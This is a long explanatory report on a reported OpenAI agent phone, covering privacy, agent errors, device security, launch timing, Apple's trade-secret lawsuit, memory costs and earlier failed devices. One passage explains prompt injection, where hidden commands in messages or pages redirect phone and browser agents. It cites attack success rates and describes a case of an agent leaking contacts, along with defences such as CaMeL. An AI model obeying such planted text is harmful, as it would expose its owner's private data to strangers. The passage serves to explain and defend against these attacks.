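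The owner can agree to this, but a friend who sends a message or a stranger talking at the next table has not agreed and may never know. California and some other US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before someone records it. A phone that listened all day would often break such a rule unless it discarded the sound at once, and even that might not satisfy every court.

Processing the data on the phone reduces the risk, but on-device models are limited by memory, so some of the data would go to the cloud. A summary can also be more revealing than the recording it replaces, since it is much easier to search. Microsoft ran into this problem in 2024 with Recall, a Windows feature that saved screenshots every few seconds so users could search their past activity. Security researchers found the test version stored the extracted text without adequate protection. Microsoft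 delayed the feature, encrypted the data and made it optional. The messaging app Signal still blocked Recall from capturing its windows in 2025, partly because one person's use of it exposes everyone they write to.

### Mistaken actions

An agent that makes a mistake can buy the wrong ticket or send a private message to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot that makes a mistake gives the user a wrong answer, which they may notice. Even a low error rate becomes noticeable when people use an agent all day. If an agent carried out 20 tasks a day and made a harmful mistake in one task out of 200, its owner would experience one every ten days on average, and ten million owners would together experience a million a day.

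The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask before it acts. Dots request approval before sensitive actions, and Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that the requests for access came at a natural pace and weren't annoying. But an agent that handled someone's whole phone would need approval far more often, and people who see too many prompts tend to accept them without reading. It would be better for the agent to decide whether to ask based on how hard the action is to undo. A restaurant booking is usually free to cancel, so the agent could make it and report back. Before buying a non-refundable flight, it should ask clearly, stating the date and price.

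### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot always tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page, message or document, and the agent follows it as if it came from the owner. In the restaurant example, the command could be in the friend's message, a review or the booking page, and whoever wrote it would not need to break into the phone.

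The programmer Simon Willison has described an agent as dangerous when it can read private data, encounters text from strangers, and can send information out. An agent phone would do all three by design, and couldn't make the dinner booking otherwise.

*Hijacking JARVIS*, a 2025 study, measured the problem on phones by placing misleading content in Android apps where an ordinary third party could have put it, such as a post or a product listing. The content misled the agents in about 29% of the hand-made scenarios on average. Browser agents face the same danger, and their defences have improved. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it had reduced the rate to about 1% for a newer model, against an attacker that adapted and tried repeatedly.

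A 1% success rate is still high for a phone, because an attacker can send the same text to a million people at almost no cost. If 1% of those attempts worked, 10,000 phones would carry out the attacker's instructions. Anthropic itself said that 1% remained a meaningful risk. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Limits outside the model can help where training does not. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, from 2025, draws up a plan from the owner's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted text. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going where it shouldn't. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. An operating system can apply such rules to every message, file and payment on the phone, while an app can restrict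 only itself. This may be a better reason to control the operating system than the one Kuo gives.

### What pKVM and inline hashing protect

According to Android Authority, the security features in Kuo's May list were pKVM and inline hashing. Both protect the phone against tampering.

On an ordinary phone, the core of the operating system can read everything in working memory, so an attacker who takes it over can too. pKVM, or protected Kernel-based Virtual Machine, puts a small supervising program underneath the operating system. This program can set aside part of the memory for a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the phone. Android can't read that memory, even if an attacker controls it. OpenAI could use this kind of virtual machine to hold the agent's record of the owner's life, or the keys that unlock that record.

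A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint, so a phone can detect altered data by comparing the new fingerprint with a trusted copy. This could reveal that someone had replaced the phone's AI model or system files with altered versions. With inline hashing, the hardware calculates fingerprints as data passes through, which saves time and power. The body that sets the UFS standards lists inline hashing as a feature of UFS 5.0, so it may have come with the storage rather than because OpenAI asked for it.

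Neither feature helps when the agent misuses access that its owner gave it. Suppose the agent reads a message it has permission to read, and malicious text in the message causes it to send the owner's contacts to a stranger. The virtual machine keeps other software from reading the agent's memory, but here the agent itself sends the contacts out. The fingerprints all match because the model is genuine. To stop this, the phone would need a rule about the action, for example that the agent can't send contacts to a new recipient until the owner has approved that recipient on a screen the agent doesn't control.

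## When the phone could go on sale, and the Apple lawsuit

Kuo gave two dates for the start of mass production, and Cailian Press later gave a window for the launch.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kuo, April 2026 | Mass production | 2028 |
| Kuo, May 2026 | Mass production | First half of 2027 at the earliest |
| Cailian Press, November 2026 | Launch | Late 2027 or 2028 |

Only a 2028 launch fits all three dates. Kuo's April date rules out 2027, and his May date was only the earliest possibility, so later production doesn't contradict it. A launch in late 2027 would fit the May and November dates, but it would mean that the April date was wrong or that OpenAI had since brought the project forward, as Kuo reported in May.

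Even those two dates don't match closely. If production began in May 2027 for a December launch, the first phones would sit in warehouses for seven months, tying up money while rivals released newer ones. Brands try to avoid that, so a late-2027 launch suggests production would start around the third quarter. Kuo's shipment estimate covers 2027 and 2028 together, as Keverenge noted, so he evidently expected some phones to ship in 2027.

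### How long the trial builds take

Whether these dates are realistic depends largely on the trial builds, which are done in three rounds called the engineering, design and production validation tests (EVT, DVT and PVT). A factory can assemble a few hundred phones in a week or two, but each round takes much longer because of the testing and corrections that follow. A heat-and-humidity test may run for 500 hours, or about three weeks, and adding engineers doesn't shorten it. If a corner of the frame cracks in a drop test, the supplier may have to recut a steel mould, make new frames and send them for retesting.

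OpenAI has not published a schedule, so the durations below are assumptions about what a new phone might need. Each round includes time for testing and fixes, and the fast column shows the durations if no round is repeated.

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the detailed design and make the first tools | 2 months | 4 months |
| Engineering round (EVT) | 2 months | 3 months |
| Design round (DVT) | 2 months | 3 months |
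| Production round (PVT) | 1 month | 2 months |
| Build up stock before the launch | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | 8 months | 15 months |

A brand can save time by overlapping the stages, for instance by ordering moulds for the design round before the engineering tests finish. But if those tests go badly, it has paid for moulds it can't use. Established brands also reuse parts and test stations from the previous year's phone, which OpenAI can't do. However, Tan and other former Apple staff have taken many iPhones through these rounds, and FIH Mobile's business is building phones.

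Experience doesn't prevent delays, though. In May 2017 Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, unveiled the Essential Phone and expected to ship it in about a month, but the first customers waited about three months. A company that has never sold a phone also can't count on quick approval from mobile networks.

### The earliest launch

If Kuo's April window for settling the chip and suppliers runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, the assumed durations give these dates:

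| Chip and suppliers settled | Pace | Mass production starts | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Fast | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | Slow | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 1 April 2027 | Fast | November 2027 | December 2027 |
| 1 April 2027 | Slow | April 2028 | July 2028 |

The earliest launch is therefore August 2027, and the other three dates all fall within Cailian Press's window. Mass production would narrowly miss the first half of 2027. To meet that date, OpenAI would have had to settle everything by the end of November 2026 and then complete each round without a serious problem.

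The weakest assumption is the starting date. Kuo gave his timetable for choosing suppliers with his 2028 estimate. When he brought production forward in May, he may have thought OpenAI was choosing suppliers sooner too, and he was already naming a likely chip and types of memory. If OpenAI had settled these choices by 1 September 2026, the fast schedule would allow mass production in April 2027 and a launch in May, while the slow schedule would put the launch in December. New circuits in the MediaTek chip could delay any of these dates.

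The reported FIH Mobile order fits a launch in late 2027 or early 2028 fairly well. A brand wants its assembler in place before the engineering round, because the assembler usually builds the trial phones. If the order led to an engineering round starting in February 2027, mass production would follow between July and October, and the launch between August 2027 and January 2028. But Securities Times did not report when OpenAI placed the order. News from suppliers can take months to reach a journalist, so the project may be further along than the November date suggests. It may also be at an earlier stage, if OpenAI has only reserved capacity for a phone it is still designing.

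A launch in the first half of 2028 looks somewhat more likely than one in 2027, because a 2027 launch needs most stages to go well and a delay in any one pushes back the rest. An authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that has to approve a phone's radios, would be a better sign of timing than another supply-chain report. The FCC publishes its approvals, often within weeks or months of a launch.

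### Why OpenAI might hurry

When Kuo moved his estimate forward in May, he suggested that OpenAI might be rushing because a phone would help its pitch to investors before a share listing and because competition in agent phones was growing. Both reasons are conjecture, since people at suppliers may know that a customer has asked for parts sooner but are unlikely to know why.

The competition argument is more convincing than the one about a share listing. Google and Apple can improve their agents on phones that people already own, so each year of delay makes it harder for OpenAI to offer something noticeably better. A share listing gives OpenAI a reason to have an attractive plan for a phone, but not necessarily to start production early. Investors would also react badly to a rushed phone that didn't work.

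### What Apple alleges

The clearest outside threat to the schedule is a lawsuit Apple filed on 10 July 2026 in federal court in San Jose, California. Apple accuses OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants are Tan, an engineer named Chang Liu, io Products and two OpenAI entities. Apple did not sue Ive or any manufacturer.

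Liu worked at Apple as an electrical engineer for eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026. According to the German broadcaster DW, Apple alleges that one defendant kept a work laptop, used a login bug to get into Apple's internal network and downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files. Fortune (2026) identifies this defendant as Liu and reports that one of the files was a presentation on making and testing a type of circuit board. Apple also accuses Liu of helping Alyssa Peng, a colleague who is not a defendant, copy files without alerting Apple's security team when she left for OpenAI.

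Apple claims that Tan emailed himself information about its suppliers, along with internal industry summaries, before he left. It also alleges that former employees used job interviews to get information from current Apple employees, and coached recruits on avoiding scrutiny when they resigned. In August, Apple added that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

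The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the alleged secrets cover hardware design, engineering, manufacturing, testing and the supply chain. A new phone maker would need much of this knowledge to get through trial builds quickly. A company that knows which supplier can hold a tight tolerance, or which test catches a bad circuit board, can avoid a failed build. But engineers also learn such things through ordinary work, and they can take their general skills to a new employer. Much of the case will probably depend on how the court distinguishes those skills from Apple's secrets.

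### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first responded through its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*. In August, OpenAI called the allegations baseless and asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple and OpenAI Escalate Legal Battle over Devices* (2026). It has since argued that Apple wants to discourage employees from leaving for a competitor and is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

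OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple's side. Bloomberg's report on a 14 October hearing, republished by Claims Journal as *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), describes a filing about a person who left Apple for OpenAI and later went back. OpenAI alleges that this person sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, including images, manufacturing data and supplier information. It also alleges that they presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found nothing to support the claim and that OpenAI was trying to distract the court. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and, if the evidence supports it, to bring its own claims.

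Apple's forensic expert concluded from Liu's devices that he used a trade-secret file in March 2026, after he had joined OpenAI. The defendants' forensic expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, since Liu could have opened a file without giving it to an AI platform. The published findings don't show whether anything in the files ended up in an OpenAI design, which matters more for the phone.

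### What the court has ordered

Judge Edward Davila has granted Apple some of what it asked for, but has not decided whether anyone took trade secrets. On 13 October he allowed limited expedited discovery, an early exchange of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) lists what OpenAI had to hand over:

- copies of devices that it had already collected for the case;
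- guides, scripts and presentations for interviewing Apple employees who applied to its consumer hardware group;
- messages between Liu and Peng since the start of 2026.

OpenAI had five days to produce material it had already collected and 14 days for the rest. Davila also let Apple question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he found Apple's concern about losing digital evidence "well-taken".

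Davila refused Apple's early request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware, leaving it to the ordinary discovery process. The request suggests that Apple suspects OpenAI of using what its former employees know about finishing metal, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI copied a technique. Davila also put off several requests for "Apple Originated Information" because the term was too vague. OpenAI had complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, and he called this objection "not entirely frivolous".

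Apple had also asked on 3 August for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that the order would bar the defendants from obtaining, using or disclosing the disputed information. At the October hearing, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, but called the proposed inspection of every device containing Apple secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit inspections to a small number of people.

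Davila never had to rule on the request for a preliminary injunction, because the two sides reached an agreement, which he approved on 16 October. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information or destroy evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of relevant devices and accounts. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* (Levytam, 2026) put the number of employees whose devices OpenAI would copy at 14. OpenAI did not admit Apple's claims by signing the agreement.

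Later that month Davila granted more of Apple's requests for information about OpenAI's recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). On 28 October he set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*. Apple is still seeking damages, the return of its information and a permanent injunction, which would apply after the trial.

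### Whether the case concerns the phone

No passage that the press has quoted from the filings mentions an OpenAI phone. In its October filing, OpenAI described "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", which could include a phone. OpenAI's accusation against the employee who returned to Apple concerns at least one unreleased device, which OpenAI hasn't publicly identified. The marketing news site PPC Land links the alleged secrets to the iPhone, Apple Watch and MacBook, but those are the products Apple wants to protect, not OpenAI's.

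Apple's request for research on metal finishes and batteries could apply to a phone or to the screenless speaker, which is reportedly metal and rechargeable. The speaker is much closer to sale, so the evidence collected so far probably relates more to it than to a phone. iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) links the case to a phone in its headline, but this is a commentator's view of what is at stake and doesn't show that a phone was named in court.

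The lawsuit could affect the phone even if the filings don't mention it. OpenAI promised not to use Apple's confidential information at all, so the promise covers a phone as well as a speaker.

### What an injunction or a settlement could change

The October agreement does not stop OpenAI from designing, building or selling a phone, and it requires no change to the design if OpenAI is right that it doesn't use Apple's secrets. It still takes time, because Tan has to prepare for questioning while running the hardware team, and engineers who came from Apple may need a lawyer's opinion before suggesting a process they remember. Recruiting from Apple has also become riskier for OpenAI and for the people it wants to hire.

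Suppliers may become more cautious too. Cailian Press described Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC as established Apple suppliers, and all three have good reason to keep Apple happy. Lowenstein Sandler stresses that companies need strict controls when dealing with suppliers, to keep one customer's secrets out of another's product. A supplier might have to give OpenAI's project separate staff and equipment, or refuse to offer a finish it developed with Apple. Either would add cost or delay, but the November reports, if accurate, suggest that the lawsuit has not scared these suppliers away.

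A permanent injunction could do more damage, depending on what it covered. Under the federal trade-secrets law, a judge can forbid the use of particular information but can't bar people from a job merely because of what they know. In exceptional cases, the judge can let a company keep using a secret if it pays a royalty. An order against one metal finish would force OpenAI to choose and test another. If OpenAI had to repeat the design and production rounds, that would add three to five months, based on the durations assumed earlier.

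The timing of such an order would matter as much as its scope. The trial starts in July 2027, the same month mass production would begin on the fastest schedule that starts in December 2026. A ruling on an injunction would probably come weeks or months after the verdict. If the phone were still in trial builds by then, OpenAI could replace the disputed part before making many units. If it were already on sale, OpenAI might have to stop selling it or pay Apple to continue. The lawsuit therefore gives OpenAI a reason to check the design for Apple's information early, even if that slows the project.

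A settlement could come sooner. OpenAI is preparing to list its shares and has reason to end the uncertainty, while Apple may want to avoid a public argument about whether it received OpenAI's files. A settlement might include a payment, outside inspections of OpenAI's designs or limits on who works on them. Losing Tan from the phone project, even for a year, could delay the phone more than a large payment would.

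Waymo's lawsuit against Uber shows one way such a case can end. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued in the same federal district in 2017 over files that an engineer had taken before joining Uber. The judge ordered Uber to keep the engineer away from its work on laser sensors, but let the rest of its self-driving programme continue. The companies settled a few days into the trial, about a year after Waymo sued. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology.

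## Sales, costs and the market OpenAI would enter

In May 2026 Kuo estimated that OpenAI could ship about 30 million phones in 2027 and 2028 combined if development goes smoothly. Some retellings misstate this estimate. King of Computer Media's *Ming-Chi Kuo* (2026), for example, gives 30 million as a target for 2028 alone. Shipments are phones sent to shops and mobile networks, so the figure could include phones still unsold at the end of 2028.

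The market research firm IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million smartphones in 2027 and 982 million in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Thirty million OpenAI phones would be 1.6% of the two years' combined shipments. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to be about 81% of their 2025 level in 2027 and 86% in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). Applying those percentages to IDC's count of 1.27 billion phones in 2025 would put OpenAI's share at 1.4%.

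The estimate would be harder to reach than these shares suggest. A phone with the parts Kuo listed would be expensive, so most people who buy cheap phones would not consider it. According to Counterpoint, phones with a wholesale price of at least $600 made up about a quarter of sales in 2024, and Apple sold roughly two-thirds of them. All other brands together sold about 100 million. At 15 million phones a year, OpenAI's sales would equal about 15% of that total.

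Google's Pixel is probably the best comparison, since Google is also a software company with a huge number of users. It shipped about 10 million Pixels in 2023, seven years after the first model, according to IDC. Samsung ships around 35 million phones a year in its main flagship series, the Galaxy S. By Kuo's estimate, OpenAI's first phone would ship in much larger numbers than the Pixel and a little under half the numbers of the Galaxy S. Apple sold about 17 million iPhones in the first 18 months, though far fewer people were buying smartphones then.

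ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Thirty million phones would mean one sale for every 40 weekly users, or one for every three or four subscribers. The true ratios are probably less favourable. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, and the subscriber figure includes business plans, whose users may not choose their own phones.

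### What a late launch does to the estimate

The 30 million figure covers two calendar years, so a later launch leaves less time to reach it. The table uses the four launch months from the earlier schedule, with sales assumed to begin on the first of the month.

| Launch | Months on sale by the end of 2028 | Phones needed per month | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 17 | 1.8 million | 21 million |
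| December 2027 | 13 | 2.3 million | 28 million |
| March 2028 | 10 | 3.0 million | 36 million |
| July 2028 | 6 | 5.0 million | 60 million |

To meet the estimate with a December 2027 launch, OpenAI would have to sell phones almost three times as fast as Google sold Pixels in 2023. At 15 million a year, it would sell about 16 million by the end of 2028. If it launched in mid-2028, it could not meet the estimate.

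iDrop News' *OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT Phone’ for 2027* doubts that OpenAI could have more than a prototype by 2027, and recalls that Kuo once predicted Apple would sell 20 million folding iPhones by 2023. Apple did not enter that market until the second half of 2026. A shipment estimate tied to particular years is only as good as the launch date behind it. The 30 million is best read as what OpenAI might ship if it launched by mid-2027 and the phone were a hit.

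### The memory shortage

OpenAI would be buying memory while prices are rising fast. Phones and AI data centres compete for the same two kinds of chip, DRAM for working memory and NAND for storage, and memory makers earn more by selling to data centres. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reported that memory prices had risen more than 300% in a year.

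In its December forecast, IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to their lowest level since 2012. It expects the average price of a phone to rise 28.7% in 2026, to $586, and 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Such forecasts change quickly. IDC's forecast for the 2026 fall in shipments was 13.9% in the spring and 16.7% in August.

The expected fall is in cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop by 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, while the whole market shrinks by 314 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore grow by about 39 million, partly because some cheap models will now cost more than $200.

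The loss of cheap phones also explains much of the rise in the average price. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025, so the increase over two years is 50%. If phones under $200 sold for an average of $130 in 2025 and $150 in 2027, the average for all other phones would rise from about $690 to $805, or 17%. OpenAI would enter a part of the market where prices are rising but demand is holding up fairly well.

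Getting enough memory may be a bigger problem than paying for it. AI customers have secured about half of available production through long-term agreements and orders, and much of the new capacity due in 2028 will go to them first, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). In a long-term agreement, a buyer commits to a set amount for several years, sometimes paying in advance, and the supplier reserves capacity in return. Apple can make that commitment because it knows roughly how many iPhones it will sell. OpenAI has no phone sales history, so it would have to either commit to memory for millions of phones or buy what is left at the current price. Jeronimo expects the winners to be companies with "the scale and supply leverage" to keep customers buying at higher prices.

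OpenAI has some leverage that other new phone brands lack, because it is also a very large buyer of data-centre memory. A supplier that wants its data-centre business, such as Samsung, might set aside some phone memory for it too. But memory makers could instead sell every chip that OpenAI put in a phone to a data centre. A million phones with 16 GB each would need 16,000 terabytes of DRAM, about as much low-power memory as there is in 940 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server racks.

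IDC expects the memory shortage to ease somewhat in the second half of 2028, although *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites industry sources who think it could last until 2029 or 2030. Memory for a phone launched in late 2027 would have to be bought while prices were close to their peak. Launching a year later might make the phone cheaper to build, but would leave almost no time to reach Kuo's figure of 30 million phones.

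### What a flagship would cost to build

The investment bank TD Cowen estimated in 2024 that the parts in an iPhone 16 Pro Max cost about $485, including roughly $40 for 8 GB of working memory and 256 GB of storage. The table shows costs if the $40 was split evenly between the two, storage stays at 256 GB, and all other parts still cost $445. It multiplies the price of memory and storage by four, to match IDC's August figure, and by five, to include the further 20–30% rise that IDC expected in the last quarter of 2026.

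| Working memory | All parts at 2024 prices | Memory at four times the price | Memory at five times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | $495 | $645 | $695 |
| 16 GB | $505 | $685 | $745 |
| 24 GB | $525 | $765 | $845 |

Choosing 24 GB of memory over 12 GB would have added $30 to the cost of the phone at 2024 prices, and would now add $120 to $150. OpenAI may therefore have to choose between a phone that relies heavily on the cloud and one that costs noticeably more than its rivals.

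These are rough estimates, and big buyers with long-term agreements will pay less than the general price for memory. The estimates look plausible beside Counterpoint's figures, in which memory makes up nearly half the component cost of a phone sold wholesale for $400 to $600. In the table, memory makes up 35% of the cost of a 16 GB flagship when memory prices are four times their 2024 level. A lower share makes sense because a flagship's other parts are more expensive.

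The table probably understates OpenAI's costs in one respect. Apple designs its own processors and pays only to have them made, while OpenAI would also pay for MediaTek's design work and profit. That could add $100 or more per phone.

### How OpenAI could make money from a phone

The simplest way for OpenAI to make money from the phone is to sell it for more than it costs to make. Apple does this very successfully, but most other brands earn little from hardware. OpenAI could also use the phone to sell ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost $8, $20 or at least $100 a month, depending on the plan. Or it could charge the businesses its agent deals with, such as a restaurant that gets a booking or a shop that makes a sale.

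Fees from app developers look less promising. If the phone used Google's Play Store, Google would collect the commission on apps. OpenAI could charge developers to appear in its agent's suggestions, and it already has a growing advertising business. But people let an agent choose a restaurant because they expect it to choose well, and they may stop if they suspect the restaurant paid to be suggested.

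Suppose OpenAI sells a 16 GB phone for $1,100 and its parts cost $785, which is the $685 from the table plus $100 for the more expensive processor.

| Item | Amount per phone |
|---|---|
| Price | $1,100 |
| Kept by shops and mobile networks | −$110 |
| Parts | −$785 |
| Assembly, patent licences, shipping and repairs | −$105 |
| Left for OpenAI | $100 |

If OpenAI sells 10 million phones in a year, it makes $1 billion before paying for development and marketing. Suppose one buyer in five also starts a $20-a-month subscription because of the phone. Those 2 million people would pay $480 million a year. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), so it would keep about $190 million after the cost of running the service. If the agent also handled $500 of purchases a year for each owner and OpenAI took 2%, it would earn another $100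 million. The total would be about $1.3 billion, more than three-quarters of it from the phone itself.

That profit depends heavily on the price of memory. If memory went from four to five times its 2024 price, the parts for each phone would cost $60 more and the margin would fall from $100 to $40. OpenAI could charge more, but each increase would put off some buyers.

Giving every buyer a free year of the $20 plan would be expensive, because the people most likely to buy an OpenAI phone already pay for ChatGPT. If half of the 10 million buyers were already on that plan, OpenAI would lose $1.2 billion in subscriptions. At the same gross margin, serving the other half would cost about $730 million. The project would lose about $800 million in its first year instead of making $1.3 billion. A free trial of three months would cost a quarter as much, and some people would pay for the plan afterwards.

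### OpenAI's finances and its delayed listing

OpenAI's revenue and operating losses are both growing. Huxiu reports that revenue rose from about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while the operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), revenue grew about 50% in the third quarter, to roughly $10 billion, and the operating loss reached $13.5 billion.

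Growth then seems to have stalled. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal put annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. The published statement did not mention devices.

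In the worked example, 10 million phones would bring in about $9.9 billion, a fifth of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The $1.3 billion profit would cover only about nine days of losses at the third-quarter rate. A successful phone could therefore add substantially to OpenAI's revenue while barely reducing its losses. The phone's long-term value would depend more on helping OpenAI keep subscribers and rely less on Apple and Google.

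OpenAI would also have to pay for parts before it sold any phones. At $785 per phone, parts for the first 2 million would cost about $1.6 billion. Raising money has become harder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. The parts would cost about 8% of the $20 billion. OpenAI could afford that, but it would have less to spend on data centres.

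OpenAI's plan to list shares has also slipped. In May, Kuo expected a listing by the end of the year, and the company filed confidentially in June. In September it ruled out listing this year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Altman said the company would not rush. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

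Even on that timetable, the phone would almost certainly go on sale after the listing. But a company going public has to describe its business and main risks in a prospectus, so OpenAI might have to be more specific about its devices than it has been. Leaving out the phone would suggest the project was small, uncertain or far off.

### Three devices that failed

Amazon released the Fire Phone in July 2014 for $649, or $199 with a two-year AT&T contract, about the same price as an iPhone. It ran Amazon's version of Android without Google's services, so it had no Play Store and lacked many popular apps. Its main attractions were a display that seemed to have depth when the owner moved their head and a tool that recognised products so the owner could buy them from Amazon. These were more useful to Amazon than to its customers. Within seven weeks Amazon had cut the contract price to 99 cents,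 and in October it took a charge of about $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. It stopped selling the phone in 2015.

The HTC First, released in April 2013, cost $99 with an AT&T contract. HTC built it, and Facebook, which then had about 1.1 billion monthly users, supplied Home, software that filled the lock screen and home screen with friends' photos and posts. AT&T reportedly sold fewer than 15,000 and cut the price to 99 cents in less than a month. Many people disliked having a feed between them and their apps, and those who did want Home could download it free on several other phones.

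Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024. The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. It clipped to clothing, answered spoken questions, and had a camera and a small projector that shone text onto the wearer's palm. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong, and almost everything it did was easier on a phone. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year but reportedly received about 10,000 orders, and for part of that summer returns outpaced sales. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in, and ten days later the pins lost most of their functions.

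### How OpenAI's position compares

OpenAI has a much better AI product than Humane did. Humane's pin depended on 2024 models that often misunderstood requests, while today's agents can complete many multi-step tasks. A phone is also a safer choice than a pin, because people could still use it for calls, photos and messages when the agent failed. OpenAI can avoid Amazon's biggest mistake by licensing Android with the Play Store.

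OpenAI's huge number of users is a weaker advantage than it seems. Kuo argued in May that ChatGPT's popularity would bring news of the phone's launch to 300 to 500 million people, according to King of Computer Media. He may be right, but Facebook was about as popular in 2013, and its phone found fewer than one buyer for every 70,000 users. People can love an app without wanting a phone from the same company. Far more people pay for ChatGPT than ever paid for Facebook, which shows that they value it, but they already have it on the phones they own.

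This is the problem OpenAI shares most closely with the HTC First. If ChatGPT works nearly as well on an iPhone or a Galaxy, people have little reason to switch, and making the app worse on other phones would hurt OpenAI's main business. The phone needs to do something people want every day that the app can't do. Like Facebook Home, Kuo's home screen of agent tasks puts a stream of content where the apps used to be. People might welcome a list of useful tasks more than friends' posts, but OpenAI would be wise to keep the app icons within easy reach.

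Experienced staff don't guarantee success either. Humane's founders also came from Apple, although OpenAI's hardware team is larger. OpenAI has no established place in phone shops. Many Americans buy expensive phones from their mobile network and pay in monthly instalments. Popal and colleagues think interest-free instalments are one reason expensive phones are selling better than cheap ones during the shortage. OpenAI would need the networks to offer its phone on similar terms, or lend customers the money itself.

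### Amazon's second attempt

Amazon is reportedly working on a phone again, an AI device code-named Transformer, which Ofonagoro mentions as a sign that OpenAI's plan is not unusual. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Amazon wants the phone to work closely with its Alexa assistant, has considered AI features that could reduce the need for an app store, and might still cancel the project. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, as it does for the OpenAI phone, and no launch date is known.

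Amazon's project is modest evidence that a company can study the Fire Phone's failure and still think an AI phone is worth trying. It could also give OpenAI a strong competitor. Amazon can advertise a phone on its store's home page, include it in a Prime membership and recover some of the cost when owners buy other things. It also runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it too has dealings with memory makers that a new phone brand would normally lack.
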